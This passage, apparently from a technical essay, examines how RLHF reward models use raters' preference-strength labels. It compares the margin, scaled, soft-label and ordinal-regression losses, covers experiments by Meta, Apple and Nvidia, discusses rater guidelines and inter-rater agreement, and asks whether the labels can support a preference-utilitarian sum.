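In the earlier example of 100 raters who all choose A for a trivial improvement, a margin loss would make the gap very large, as ordinary Bradley-Terry training does. Under Apple's soft labels, the gap would settle at 1.10 if they all wrote "slightly better" and at 2.94, about 2.7 times as much, if they all wrote "significantly better". That ratio comes from Apple's choice of 0.75 and 0.95, which *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* treats as settings for the developer to choose. If Apple had picked 0.99 for the top label, that label's gap would be 4.60 and the ratio 4.2.

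With the other losses, the final gap depends on factors unrelated to the rater. A reward model has to fit many pairs with the same internal parameters, so widening one gap changes others. Developers also stop training early. Touvron and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each went through their comparisons only once, because longer training led to overfitting. The final scores need not resemble the label values. Wang and colleagues trained with labels worth 1, 2 and 3 and report Bradley-Terry scores ranging from about −35 to 5.

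### How the losses settle a disagreement

The choice of loss also determines how many weak preferences it takes to outweigh a strong one. Suppose five raters judge the same pair, and three call A "slightly better" while two give B the strongest label. If the reward model could fit this pair independently of all others, the best-fitting scores would be as follows.

| Loss | Numbers used for the weak and strong labels | Best-fitting score of A minus B |
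|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | none | +0.41 |
| Margin | 1 and 3 | +0.40 |
| Scaled | 1 and 3 | −0.69 |
| Soft labels | 0.75 and 0.95 | −0.12 |
| Ordinal regression | cutpoints at 0, 1 and 2 | −0.72 |

The scaled loss works like a weighted vote. Three "slightly better" labels give A 3 × 1 = 3 points, two "much better" labels give B 2 × 3 = 6, and the loss is lowest when A's reward minus B's is log(3/6). This gap always favors the response with more points, which makes this loss the closest of the four to a preference-utilitarian sum. But the weights count one "much better" as three times one "slightly better", whichever raters gave the labels.

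The margin loss uses the same numbers and still favors the majority. When the two scores are equal, a label with a margin of 3 gives a push of 0.95 and one with a margin of 1 gives a push of 0.73, so a strong label counts for only 1.3 weak ones. Raising the top margin would hardly help, because no label can give a push greater than 1, and even a label with a margin of 0 gives a push of 0.5 when the scores are equal. Two of the weakest labels will therefore outweigh one of the strongest, however high the developer sets the top margin.

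In practice, a disagreement like this may be removed before the loss is computed. Nvidia asked three to five people to label each pair, and Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar labels, averaged them and rounded the result. With our five raters, this procedure would keep the three "slightly better" labels and discard the two from raters who felt strongly the other way. Wang and colleagues also removed pairs whose three remaining labels were far apart or whose average rounded to zero, because they thought such pairs were likely to be noisy. These steps make sense if the raters are all estimating the same quality, but a utilitarian would want to know that the two raters whose labels were discarded cared most.

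### Why more labels cannot fix the unit

Ordinal regression learns its cutpoints from data, but the formula shows that we can't learn how Ana's and Ben's scales compare, however many labels they give.

Suppose Ana's utility for A exceeds her utility for B by d. Each time she judges the pair she perceives d plus some noise. The noise follows a logistic distribution, and s is its scale, so a larger s means that she wavers more. She writes "better" when the perceived difference lies between her cutpoints c₁ and c₂. Then

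P(Ana writes "better") = σ((c₂ − d)/s) − σ((c₁ − d)/s)

The formulas for the other labels differ only in their cutpoints. If we multiply all of Ana's utilities, cutpoints and noise by 10, the top and bottom of each fraction both grow tenfold, so the probability of every label on every pair stays the same. Her labels would therefore fit the new numbers exactly as well as the old ones, even if she labelled each pair a million times.

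The previous versions of this argument multiplied utilities and cutpoints but left out noise. Ana's inconsistency helps us measure differences on her own scale, since a person who wavers between two labels is probably near a cutpoint. If the noise is logistic, we can estimate d/s and c/s from her repeated labels, where d is a difference in utility, c is a cutpoint and s is the scale of her noise. We can then learn that one of her differences is twice another, but not how large either is in absolute terms, because we have no separate measurement of the noise.

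The Bradley-Terry model is the special case with a single cutpoint at zero. Ana then prefers A with probability σ(d/s), and training fits a reward gap of d/s, her difference in units of choice noise. Khorasani and colleagues make the same point about prompts rather than people. In their model, some prompts produce noisier choices than others, and multiplying a prompt's rewards and noise by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged.

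Khorasani and colleagues found that strong labels go with more consistent choices in HelpSteer3, a later Nvidia dataset. They set aside one rater's judgment on pairs where all the other raters had chosen the same response. The remaining rater agreed with the others 96.35 percent of the time when their labels were weak on average, and in all 2,065 cases when their labels were strong. This suggests that strength labels carry real information. But as Khorasani and colleagues point out, it doesn't show whether the gap itself is larger or only larger relative to the noise.

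### Two raters who use "better" differently

Suppose Ana uses "better" for differences from 1 to 2, and Ben uses it for differences from 2 to 4. Ana prefers A by 1.5, and Ben prefers B by 3. Ben's noise scale is also twice Ana's.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Differences that count as "better" | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Noise scale | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Difference on this pair | 1.5 in favour of A | 3 in favour of B |
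| Chance of writing "better" | 76% | 76% |
| Chance of writing a stronger label | 12% | 12% |
| Chance of a weaker label or the opposite choice | 12% | 12% |

Ana and Ben are equally likely to use each label for the response they prefer, and the sum favours B by 1.5. If we halve all of Ben's numbers, they exactly mirror Ana's and the sum is a tie. If we divide them by 4 instead, his "better" covers 0.5 to 1, his difference is 0.75, and the sum favours A by 0.75. His chance of writing "better" is 76 percent in all three cases, so the same labels are compatible with a win for B, a tie or a win for A.

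To choose among these, we have to assume something about how Ana and Ben compare, and different assumptions can lead to different choices even with the same data. Suppose Ben writes "better" 96 percent of the time on this pair and splits the other 4 percent evenly between stronger and weaker answers. Ana's figures stay as they were.

If we assume that Ana and Ben share cutpoints, then Ben's "better" also covers differences from 1 to 2, and he is steadier because his noise scale is half of Ana's. His difference is 1.5, so A and B tie when we sum the two raters' differences. If we assume instead that Ana and Ben have equal noise, then Ben is steadier because his labels are wider. His "better" covers 2 to 4 and his difference is 3, so B wins by 1.5. Both accounts predict his labels perfectly.

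We can still test the two assumptions together. If Ana and Ben had the same cutpoints and the same noise, they would use the "better" label equally often when each was in the middle of its range. Figures of 76 and 96 percent would show that at least one assumption was wrong, but not which one. Equal figures would not prove both assumptions right, because the figures in the table above are equal even though Ben's cutpoints and noise are both double Ana's.

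### Where the missing unit comes from

The training methods produce numbers on one scale, and they get the unit for that scale by assuming that raters are alike.

A margin table that applies to all raters can give their utilities a common unit. If we know that "significantly better" stands for a difference of 3 for both Ana and Ben, we can't multiply Ben's utilities by 10, because his margin would become 30. Khorasani and colleagues prove a precise version of this for a prompt with an unknown noise scale, and the same algebra applies to a rater. Known margins can fix the scale, but only if they can't all be differences between numbers assigned to the responses. For example, margins of 1 for response a over b, 1 for b over c and 2 for a over c match the numbers 2, 1 and 0, so they leave the scale open. If the margin for a over c were 1 instead, no set of numbers would match, and the margins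 would fix the scale.

That proof assumes exact comparison scores, which real labels don't provide, and combinations of comparisons that real datasets rarely contain. Khorasani and colleagues looked for prompts with such combinations and found none among 6,765 in their HelpSteer2 training data and 12 among 22,756 in HelpSteer3. More importantly, the proof assumes the margins are known. Meta's researchers tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0, but nobody measured how much more a rater liked the preferred response in a pair with a margin of 3.

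The margin can be measured in units of reward or in units of noise, and Khorasani and colleagues develop a loss for each. For a rater with a noise scale of 2, a margin of 3 in units of noise equals 6 units of reward. The ordinary margin loss sets the noise scale to 1 for everybody, which makes the two units equal.

Shared cutpoints also set a common unit in ordinal regression. *Beyond Binary Preferences* learns a single set of cutpoints from all the raters' labels, so the width of a label becomes that unit. These cutpoints can adapt to habits that everyone shares. In one of the paper's tests, shifting the training labels by one level barely changed the model's benchmark scores. But if Ben alone needs twice as large a difference before he writes "better", the shared cutpoints can't move for him without moving for Ana too. Giving each rater separate cutpoints would solve this problem, but it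 would also remove the common unit, because Ben's cutpoints could then absorb any change in his scale. Khorasani and colleagues make the same point about cutpoints that vary freely between prompts.

Every method here that uses the ordinary logistic function assumes equal noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, if the reward gaps all fall between the right cutpoints, doubling every reward and cutpoint reduces the training loss, and doubling them again reduces it further. This is because the noise stays at 1 while the rewards and cutpoints grow, and labels that the model fits perfectly look like labels without noise. The method limits this growth by adding a penalty for large cutpoints, so the size of the final reward gaps depends partly on how heavy the developer makes that penalty.

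Margin matching preference optimisation includes an explicit parameter for noise in raters' choices. Kim and colleagues turn a quality difference m into a soft label σ(γm), where γ is a "rationality coefficient". Choices are random at γ = 0 and become fully consistent as γ grows. A quality difference of 3 gives a soft label of 0.82 at γ = 0.5 and 0.96 at γ = 1.1. For some of their data, they chose the γ that best predicted held-out choices. This is a reasonable way to train a model, but it doesn't settle whether a person who chooses more consistently should count for more.

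The strongest assumption is that a single reward function serves everyone. The reward model receives a prompt and a response but no information about who is judging. It can't represent Ana as preferring A by 1.5 while Ben prefers B by 3, because there is only one gap between the two scores. If Ana chooses A and Ben chooses B, the formula must treat at least one of those choices as noise.

A single reward function avoids the problem of comparing Ana with Ben by not representing them as separate people. Comparing them would require fitting a separate reward function for each. The multiplier from the derivation above would then apply to each rater separately. With 1,000 raters, the labels would leave 999 exchange rates between the raters' scales undetermined, unless something outside the labels linked those scales.

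## Training experiments with strength labels

Developers who train on strength labels usually want to know whether the labels make a reward model more accurate. They measure accuracy as the share of test pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response labeled as better. This measure depends only on the sign of each reward gap, so multiplying all of a model's scores by ten would not change its accuracy. An accuracy test can therefore show that strength labels help a model predict which response people prefer, but not that its reward gaps are the right size.

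### Meta's margins in Llama 2 and Llama 3

In 2023, Touvron and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 2's helpfulness reward model. One had no margin, one had small margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, from the strongest label to the weakest), and one had large margins (3, 2, 1 and 0). They tested all three on comparisons from Meta's own raters that they had kept out of training. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model agreed with the rater.

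| Label on the test pair | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Better | 66.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.3 |
| Average | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.9 |

The margins raised average accuracy by about half a point. Most of the gain came from pairs labeled "significantly better", where the large margins added 1.6 points. On pairs with the weakest label, the large margins did slightly worse than no margin. Meta held out 1,000 test pairs from each of 14 weekly batches, so the average for any one model has a standard error of at least 0.4 points. Meta tested all three models on the same pairs, which makes the comparison more reliable than separate tests would be, but half a point is a small effect.

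Touvron and colleagues also plotted the scores on the test set and found that the margin pushed them towards the extremes, splitting them into two clusters. The split was more pronounced with the large margins. They saw this as a reason to work on calibrating rewards, because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to a change in the distribution of scores. The split is also a problem for anyone who wants to read reward gaps as strengths of preference, because if most scores sit in one of two clusters, most gaps will be close to either zero or the distance between the clusters.

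In another check, Touvron and colleagues asked three reviewers to rate the quality of each response in a test set on a seven-point scale. Responses with higher ratings also got higher reward scores on average. This shows that the scores follow the reviewers' collective judgment of quality, but they may not correctly measure how much better one response is than another.

Meta dropped the margin a year later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that it helped less as the amount of data grew. One plausible reason is that strength labels and a large number of comparisons give a reward model some of the same information. A single "significantly better" label suggests that most people would choose that response, and with enough comparisons of similar responses the model can learn this from the choices alone. If so, the labels became redundant for predicting choices. They could still carry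 information about how much people care, which more choices would not replace.

Meta's raters continued to give strength labels for Llama 3, on a scale of "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "marginally better". Meta used the labels to filter the training data for both the reward model and direct preference optimisation (DPO), keeping pairs with the top two labels and discarding pairs with similar responses. After this filtering, a margin could only have separated "significantly better" from "better".

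Filtering makes sense if weak labels mostly mark pairs that raters can hardly tell apart. But it is a drastic way to add up preferences, because it gives the top two labels equal weight and the others none. In the earlier example, three of five raters call A "slightly better" and two give B the strongest label. The filter removes the three labels for A, so B wins two to nothing. B would still win if a thousand raters called A slightly better, although a thousand slight preferences could easily outweigh two strong ones in a preference-utilitarian sum.

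### What other developers do with the labels

Developers have not settled on one use for strength labels. Meta used them to filter data, Apple turned them into soft labels, and Nvidia's researchers have tried several loss functions. Lambert writes that training on the size of a preference "has not converged as a standard practice".

Some developers get a margin without asking for a strength label. Lambert describes a method in which raters score each response separately from 1 to 5 and the developer subtracts one score from the other, so scores of 5 and 2 give a margin of 3. This assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is worth as much as the step from 4 to 5, and that all raters use the scale the same way.

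The accounts from Meta and Apple date from 2024 and 2025. Companies change their training methods quickly, so these accounts are weak evidence about how they train models in late 2026.

### Weighting strong labels more heavily

Wang and colleagues at Nvidia made a similar comparison on public data, with a larger apparent gain. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a reward model on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference. They tested it on RewardBench, a public benchmark of 2,985 tasks in four categories: chat, harder chat, safety, and reasoning. Each task has a prompt, a response that counts as better, and one that counts as worse. The overall score is the average of the four category scores.

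They trained a model with each loss, both from scratch and from a starting model that had already learned to predict raters' helpfulness scores. That starting model scored 93.0 before any training on comparisons.

| Loss | From scratch | From the helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss did best in both columns. The margin loss tied with ordinary training when the model was trained from scratch, and did not improve on the starting score when training began from the helpfulness model. Extrapolating the scaled model's weight changes beyond the end of training brought its score to 94.1.

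The ordinary loss and the margin loss tied overall, but their scores differed by category. In the runs from scratch, the margin model scored 4.1 points higher on safety and 3.1 points lower on reasoning. The ordinary loss had the best reasoning score of the three, at 97.9 against 96.0 for the scaled loss. The ranking therefore depends on how much one values each category. Small gaps are also harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues used RewardBench both to select the models and to compare them. For each loss, they tried several learning rates and reported the saved version with the highest RewardBench score among those they evaluated.

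Wang and colleagues suggest that giving strong labels extra weight helps because the scaled loss makes the best use of the information about strength. They also point out that raters make more mistakes on slight preferences than on strong ones, so a loss that gives slight preferences less weight is less affected by those mistakes. Under this second explanation, the weights of 1, 2 and 3 work like the weights a statistician gives to measurements of different precision. A strong label counts for more because it is more likely to be right about which response is better, which would be true even if every rater cared equally about every pair.

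Wang and colleagues' tests of data cleaning support the same conclusion. The model that scored 93.7 had learned from the three most similar labels on each pair, with the most contested pairs left out. The score fell to 92.7 when they put the contested pairs back, and to 92.3 when they also used all the labels on each pair. It is unsurprising that removing dissent raised the score, because RewardBench has one right answer for every task. In the reasoning category, for instance, the better response is a correct solution and the worse one is incorrect, so a rater who disagrees with that ranking is mistaken.

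Wang and colleagues also built comparisons from the separate helpfulness scores, much like the subtraction Lambert describes. With the scaled loss and the same starting model, these comparisons gave 92.9, against 93.7 with labels that raters chose while comparing the two responses. Asking raters directly about the difference seems to help, though the gain is again below one point.

The advantage of the scaled loss nearly vanished when Wang and colleagues used the three losses to train language models through DPO. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, the ordinary, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, each with an uncertainty of about ±3 points. The original model had scored 55.7. On AlpacaEval, another test of how well models follow instructions, the scores were 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0, with standard errors of about 1.7.

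### Predicting the label as well as the choice

*Beyond Binary Preferences* compares ordinal regression with the three losses that use hand-picked numbers. The experiments used three smaller base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B), the two Nvidia datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and two benchmarks. The RewardBench averages below are for the version of ordinal regression that did best overall. This version uses the same cutpoints whichever response the rater prefers.

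| Training data and base model | Margin | Scaled | Soft labels | Ordinal regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |

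Ordinal regression had the highest average in three of the six cases. The scaled loss had the highest in both cases with Mistral, and soft labels had the highest with Zephyr on HelpSteer2. On the other benchmark, RM-Bench, this version of ordinal regression came first in four of six cases. It is probably the best of these methods on average, but the choice of base model matters about as much as the choice of loss.

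The benchmarks also rank the older methods differently. The scaled loss beat the margin loss in five of the six RewardBench comparisons, which fits what Wang and colleagues found with a much larger model. On RM-Bench, the margin loss beat the scaled loss in four of six. These results give little support to the claim that either loss correctly turns "significantly better" into a number.

Ordinal regression can also predict the strength label itself, which tests strength more directly than accuracy does. On 448 pairs from HelpSteer2, with seven possible labels ranging from "much better" for one response through a tie to "much better" for the other, the model predicted the exact label for 29.7 percent of pairs and was within one level for 72.5 percent. When cutpoints were fitted to finished reward models trained with the other three losses, the best of those losses got 16.1 percent exactly right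 and 48.7 percent within one level.

About 21 percent of the test pairs are ties, and Wang and colleagues' figures for HelpSteer2 imply that about 55 percent of pairs are either ties or slight preferences. A model that always answered "tie" would therefore get about 21 percent exactly right and about 55 percent within one level. The model trained with ordinal regression clearly does better than this, so it has learned something about strength from the text of the responses. The models trained with the other three losses do worse than the constant guess on both measures, even though their training also used the labels. Each label is a rounded average of several raters' labels, so predicting it accurately wouldn't show that a model can predict how strongly any one rater feels.

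The paper also compares ordinal regression with ordinary Bradley-Terry training, which ignores strength. With Llama and HelpSteer2, ordinal regression made 282 errors on RewardBench and ordinary training made 433. In those errors, the worse response outscored the better one by an average of 0.50 under ordinal regression and 3.83 under ordinary training. The paper presents this as an 87 percent reduction in the severity of errors. But each average is in its own model's reward units, and ordinal regression includes a penalty that keeps cutpoints, and therefore rewards, small. Dividing all of the ordinary model's scores by ten would cut its average error to 0.38 without changing any of its choices. A fair comparison requires putting the two models' scores on a common scale first, for instance by dividing each error by the model's typical gap.

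### Moving every label by one level

*Beyond Binary Preferences* includes a test that appears relevant to raters who use the labels differently. It imitates raters who consistently overstate or understate strength by moving training labels one level up or down. When every label was moved, the RewardBench average was 84.6, compared with 84.3 for the original labels. Replacing half the labels with random ones lowered the average to 75.7, and replacing all of them lowered it to 53.2, close to guessing.

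The procedure changes each label at random, independently of the others, so it does not create consistent raters. A label of "better" becomes "slightly better" or "much better" with equal chance, so the errors tend to cancel out over many pairs. A move of one level also cannot reverse a preference. At worst, it turns "slightly better" into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference. Such changes should have little effect on results from a benchmark that checks only which response scores higher.

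Shared cutpoints can adapt to a habit that all raters have, but not to one that only Ben has. To measure how much harm a habit like Ben's does, researchers would have to shift all the labels from some raters in the same direction and leave the other raters' labels unchanged.

In the paper's test, the RewardBench average was 80.8 with three quarters of the labels moved and 84.6 with all of them moved. Corrupting more labels should not raise the score, so differences of nearly 4 points can probably arise from chance in training. Many of the differences between losses in the table above are no larger than that, and each entry comes from a single random seed.

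### Margins with a scale for each prompt

In the most recent of these experiments, from September 2026, Khorasani and colleagues kept margins of 1, 2 and 3 for the three strengths and added a learned scale for each prompt, to allow for noisier choices on some prompts. They trained five auxiliary models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and used each model to score the comparisons it had not seen. They then trained a small network to predict a scale for each prompt from those scores and the strength labels. They kept the scale between 0.5 and 2, with a geometric mean of 1 over the training prompts.

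In their best-performing loss, the scale determines how much weight a comparison gets once the reward gap has reached the margin. At that point, a comparison on a prompt with a scale of 0.5 gets four times the weight of one on a prompt with a scale of 2, whatever their strength labels. This version also divides each response's score by its length, so that long responses don't produce large gaps just because they are long.

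One experiment compared responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on HelpSteer3, with those from a model trained by ordinary DPO. A separate Skywork reward model judged which response was better on 800 prompts.

| Training method | Uses strength labels | Win rate against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margins | yes | 54.8% |
| Soft labels | yes | 45.8% |
| SimPO, which adjusts for length | no | 58.9% |
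| Margins, adjusted for length | yes | 56.6% |
| Margins, adjusted for length, with a learned scale | yes | 65.3% |

The full method clearly beats the alternatives, and much of its lead comes from the learned scale. When the last two methods in the table were compared directly, the one with the learned scale won 57.7 percent of the time (95 percent interval, 54.3 to 61.0). On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, its length-corrected win rate against reference answers from GPT-4-Turbo was 21.6 percent, compared with 17.8 percent without the learned scale and 16.4 percent for ordinary DPO.

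The evidence for strength labels themselves is weaker. Fixed margins won 54.8 percent of the time with this model, but only 50.6 percent (interval 47.2 to 53.9) with a smaller one of about 1 billion parameters. SimPO, which ignores strength, had a higher win rate than fixed margins with both models. Kim and colleagues' version of soft labels did worse than ordinary DPO. How much the labels help therefore depends a lot on how the loss uses them, and developers can get gains of a similar size from a change unrelated to preference strength.

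The learned scale is specific to each prompt, and the main training data contain only one overall label for each comparison, so the scale doesn't measure differences between raters. Ana and Ben would get the same scale whenever they judged the same prompt. The scale isn't a clean measure of uncertainty either, because Khorasani and colleagues warn that it may reflect the difficulty of the task, an unclear prompt or errors in the auxiliary models. They also prove that, without the adjustment for length, two prompts can get different scales just because response lengths vary more on one than on the other.

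### What a test of the unit would have to vary

These experiments vary the loss, the data cleaning, the base model and the scale for each prompt. An experiment to test whether a method compares raters correctly would also have to vary how different raters use the labels, or how much they have at stake.

Suppose 50 raters prefer a short answer and call it "much better", while 50 prefer a long one and call it "slightly better". With weights of 3 and 1, the scaled loss gives the short answer a total weight of 150 and the long answer 50, and the best-fitting reward gap is 1.1 in favour of the short answer. The gap is in the right direction if the first group cares more, but if both groups care equally and the first just uses stronger words, the preference-utilitarian sum is a tie. If the test raters divide in the same way, the model agrees with half of them in both cases, so accuracy can't distinguish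 the two.

Researchers could test whether the wording of the instructions alone changes the result by training two models on labels from the same people. For the first model, they would tell the raters who like short answers to use the strongest label freely and the others to use it sparingly. For the second, they would swap the instructions. The raters' preferences would be the same, so a correct sum of them should not change. Under the scaled loss, the gap in this example would go from 1.1 in favour of the short answer to 1.1 in favour of the long one.

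A result like that would show that the method wrongly counts a habit of wording as a strong preference. To find out which group actually cares more, the researchers would still need another measure of what each rater has at stake, such as how much money the rater would give up to get the preferred answer.

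## What raters are told and how consistently they use the labels

The meaning of a strength label depends on what the developer asked the rater. Some developers ask for a judgment of quality under written rules, some ask how sure the rater is, and a few ask which response the rater would like to receive. Only the last question is about the rater's own preferences, which are what a preference-utilitarian sum adds up. The wording of the instructions therefore matters even before we compare raters.

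### Rules for choosing a label

Nvidia's published rules for HelpSteer2-Preference leave raters little room to report how strongly they feel. Wang and colleagues told raters to compare responses on four qualities, in order of priority: following the prompt's instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity. The right label depends largely on which of these qualities differs between the two responses.

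- "Slightly better" is for minor differences or matters of personal preference. The responses should be equally correct and follow the instructions equally well.
- "Better" is for a clear difference that falls short of the top label, for instance when both responses are correct and follow the instructions but one is clearer.
- "Much better" is for a significant difference, for instance when one answer is correct and the other is not, or when only one follows all the instructions.

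Suppose Ben is rating two answers that are equally correct and clear, but he can't stand the jokey tone of one. He should label the other "slightly better" however strong his dislike is, because it is a personal preference. The top label, "much better", can also go to a difference that hardly anyone cares about. In Nvidia's example, the prompt asks for a list of four items lettered from d onwards. If one response starts from a instead, the other is rated "much better" because the first broke an instruction.

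Raters could not declare a tie, because Wang and colleagues wanted them to look harder at small differences. If two responses seemed otherwise equal, the rater had to choose the shorter one. Some "slightly better" labels may therefore reflect this rule rather than a preference.

Meta's rules for Llama 2 also limited what raters could express. Touvron and colleagues left out of the safety data any pair where the rater had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one, however strong the preference, because they believed that people would prefer the safer response.

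### Confidence and desire

Llama 2's lowest label also covers cases where the rater is unsure, so it can hide a large difference. Suppose two answers recommend different doses of a medicine and a rater can't tell which dose is right. The difference may be enormous, but the rater should choose the same label as for two answers that differ only by a misplaced comma. For Llama 3, Meta dropped the word "unsure". According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, raters chose a level based on how much more they preferred one response to the other. That is closer to a question about strength, though a rater working from Meta's guidelines may still take "prefer" to mean "judge better".

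In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early study of training on human comparisons, raters used a nine-point scale to mark how confident they were that one summary was better than another. On this scale, someone who is certain that a summary is a tiny bit better should give it the top rating. Apple's soft labels, which turn "significantly better" into a 95 percent chance of preferring a response, would suit confidence ratings better than strength ratings.

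*AlpacaFarm* (2023) instructed raters to use two different criteria, deciding "based on your judgment and based on your own preference". A rater who thinks the longer answer is more accurate but would rather read the shorter one can't tell from the instructions which to choose. Raters chose "slightly better" about 18 percent of the time, partly because the researchers told them to use it for pairs that differed only marginally, such as in punctuation.

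*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) asked 87 people to compare pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal facts about them and the other did not. The instructions were to "judge purely on which response you would prefer to receive as a user". The scale ran from "much better" for one response, through "about the same", to "much better" for the other.

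One participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. Both answers suggested two blocks of work that day, and one of them placed the first block at noon because the participant tends to be most productive then. The participant called the other answer "much better" and gave no reason. Both answers did what the participant had asked, so Nvidia's rules would probably have limited the label to "better" or "slightly better".

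Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, gave raters even more freedom. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with language models and rate each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it to the rater, and raters received no guidelines on what made a response good. Kirk and colleagues wanted subjective answers that showed intensity, and accepted that the scores would be harder to compare between people than rankings.

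So raters may use a strong label to express a judgment of quality, a high degree of confidence or a strong desire. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) draws a related distinction between three roles, in which raters extend the designers' own judgment, provide independent evidence about facts, or exercise authority as representatives of the wider population. Nvidia's rules fit the first role. Confidence ratings suit the second, since it makes sense to trust witnesses more when they are surer. The third role doesn't obviously call for strength labels, because representatives often have equal votes however strongly they feel.

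Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the right role for each. A developer who followed this advice could ask raters which response is correct, how sure they are, and how much they would mind getting the other response. Only the last rating would belong in a preference-utilitarian sum.

### What a shared rubric makes comparable

Unlike free ratings, detailed rules give us a reason, apart from the labels themselves, to think that raters share a cutpoint. We have such a reason if Ana and Ben have both learned to use "much better" when one answer is correct and the other is not, and training and worked examples strengthen it. For judgments of quality, this is a good reply to the worry that each rater uses a private scale.

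But the cutpoint they share is on a scale of quality. Suppose Ana is a nurse checking a dose and Ben is settling a bet, and each compares a correct answer with a wrong one. Both should write "much better", and Ana should still write "much better" if her stake became a hundred times larger. The more faithfully raters follow such a rubric, the less we can learn from their labels about how much they care, because they are applying the rubric's criteria instead of their own priorities.

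A developer could instead write a rubric about stakes, for instance by reserving the top label for errors that could injure the user. Raters would then estimate how much a typical user stands to lose, and adding up their labels would come closer to a utilitarian calculation. The developer would still have to decide which losses count equally for different people, so the rubric would contain the moral stipulation that List described. This may be reasonable, but the developer, not the raters, would supply the common unit.

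### How far raters agree

Researchers often measure consistency with Cohen's kappa, which compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement that chance would produce. Wang and colleagues used a weighted version, in which the penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of its size. Labels three steps apart count nine times as much as labels one step apart. The formula is

κ = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance)

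Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each rater used every label as often as they actually did, but without regard to the responses. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

On the raw HelpSteer2-Preference labels, kappa was 0.489, so the average penalty was about half of what chance would produce. Wang and colleagues call this moderate agreement. The filtering described earlier raised kappa in two steps. The first step kept the three closest labels for each pair and dropped the 10 percent of pairs where those three still spanned more than two points on the scale from −3 to 3, which raised kappa to 0.843. The second step dropped the 22 percent of remaining pairs whose average label rounded to zero, such as a pair with labels of −1, −1 and 1, which raised it to 0.878.

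Filtering like this produces high agreement almost by itself. Suppose three raters label every pair at random, picking each of the six labels equally often. Their kappa is 0. If we drop every pair whose labels span more than two points or average out to zero, a quarter of the pairs remain. The three raters picked the same response by chance on all the remaining pairs, and kappa for those pairs is 0.86.

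Nvidia's raters were clearly not guessing, since kappa was 0.489 before filtering, well above zero, and about 70 percent of the pairs survived the filtering. The kappa of 0.878 after filtering is a very poor measure of how well the raters agreed, and the raw figure is much better.

The labels closely follow judgments of helpfulness. Before comparing two responses, Nvidia's raters scored each one for helpfulness on a five-point scale. The difference between the two scores correlated at 0.90 with the final strength label, and 93 percent of the strongest labels went with a difference of 3 or 4 points. The same people gave both the scores and the label in one task, so some of this agreement comes from raters keeping their labels consistent with the scores they had just given. The agreement still supports reading the labels as judgments of quality, which is their intended meaning under the rules.

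Irrelevant factors seem to influence weak labels more than strong ones. Raters preferred the second response in 41.6 percent of pairs and the first in 36.5 percent. Most of that gap came from "slightly better" labels, with 18.5 percent for the second response and 14.8 percent for the first. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that raters favoured the response they read last.

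### Why the HelpSteer3 audit found perfect agreement

In the HelpSteer3 test described earlier, Khorasani and colleagues compared one held-out rater with the others on pairs where the others all chose the same response. The table sorts the results by the average strength of the others' labels.

| Average strength of the other labels | Held-out labels | Agreement in direction |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1 to 1.5) | 3,236 | 96.35% |
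| Middle (between 1.5 and 2.5) | 1,864 | 100% |
| High (2.5 to 3) | 2,065 | 100% |

The perfect scores result from how Nvidia cleaned the data, so they are not strong evidence that the labels are reliable. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes using the same filter as before, which removed every pair whose three labels spanned more than two points. Suppose two raters labelled A "better", which scores 2. A third rater who preferred B would have scored −1 or lower, at least three points away, and Nvidia would have dropped the pair. A pair whose raters disagreed about which response was better could remain only if all three labels were "slightly better", two for one response and one for the other. Agreement at middle and high strength therefore had to be 100 percent.

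The audit's counts confirm this. A label counts as held-out only if the pair's other two raters agree with each other, so a unanimous pair supplies three held-out labels and a pair that splits two to one supplies only the dissenting label. The audit has 7,165 held-out labels from 2,467 pairs, so 118 pairs must have split two to one. Those 118 dissenting labels are 3.65 percent of the held-out labels at low strength, which is exactly the reported shortfall from perfect agreement.

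The audit therefore can't show that strong labels predict agreement better than weak ones, though a test on the labels from before the cleaning might. Khorasani and colleagues warn that their result does not show that the labels are equally spaced or that they measure confidence. The higher agreement among Meta's raters on strongly labeled pairs, mentioned earlier, is better evidence that the strength labels are meaningful.

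### Asking the same person again

Repeated judgments show whether a label reflects a lasting preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices.

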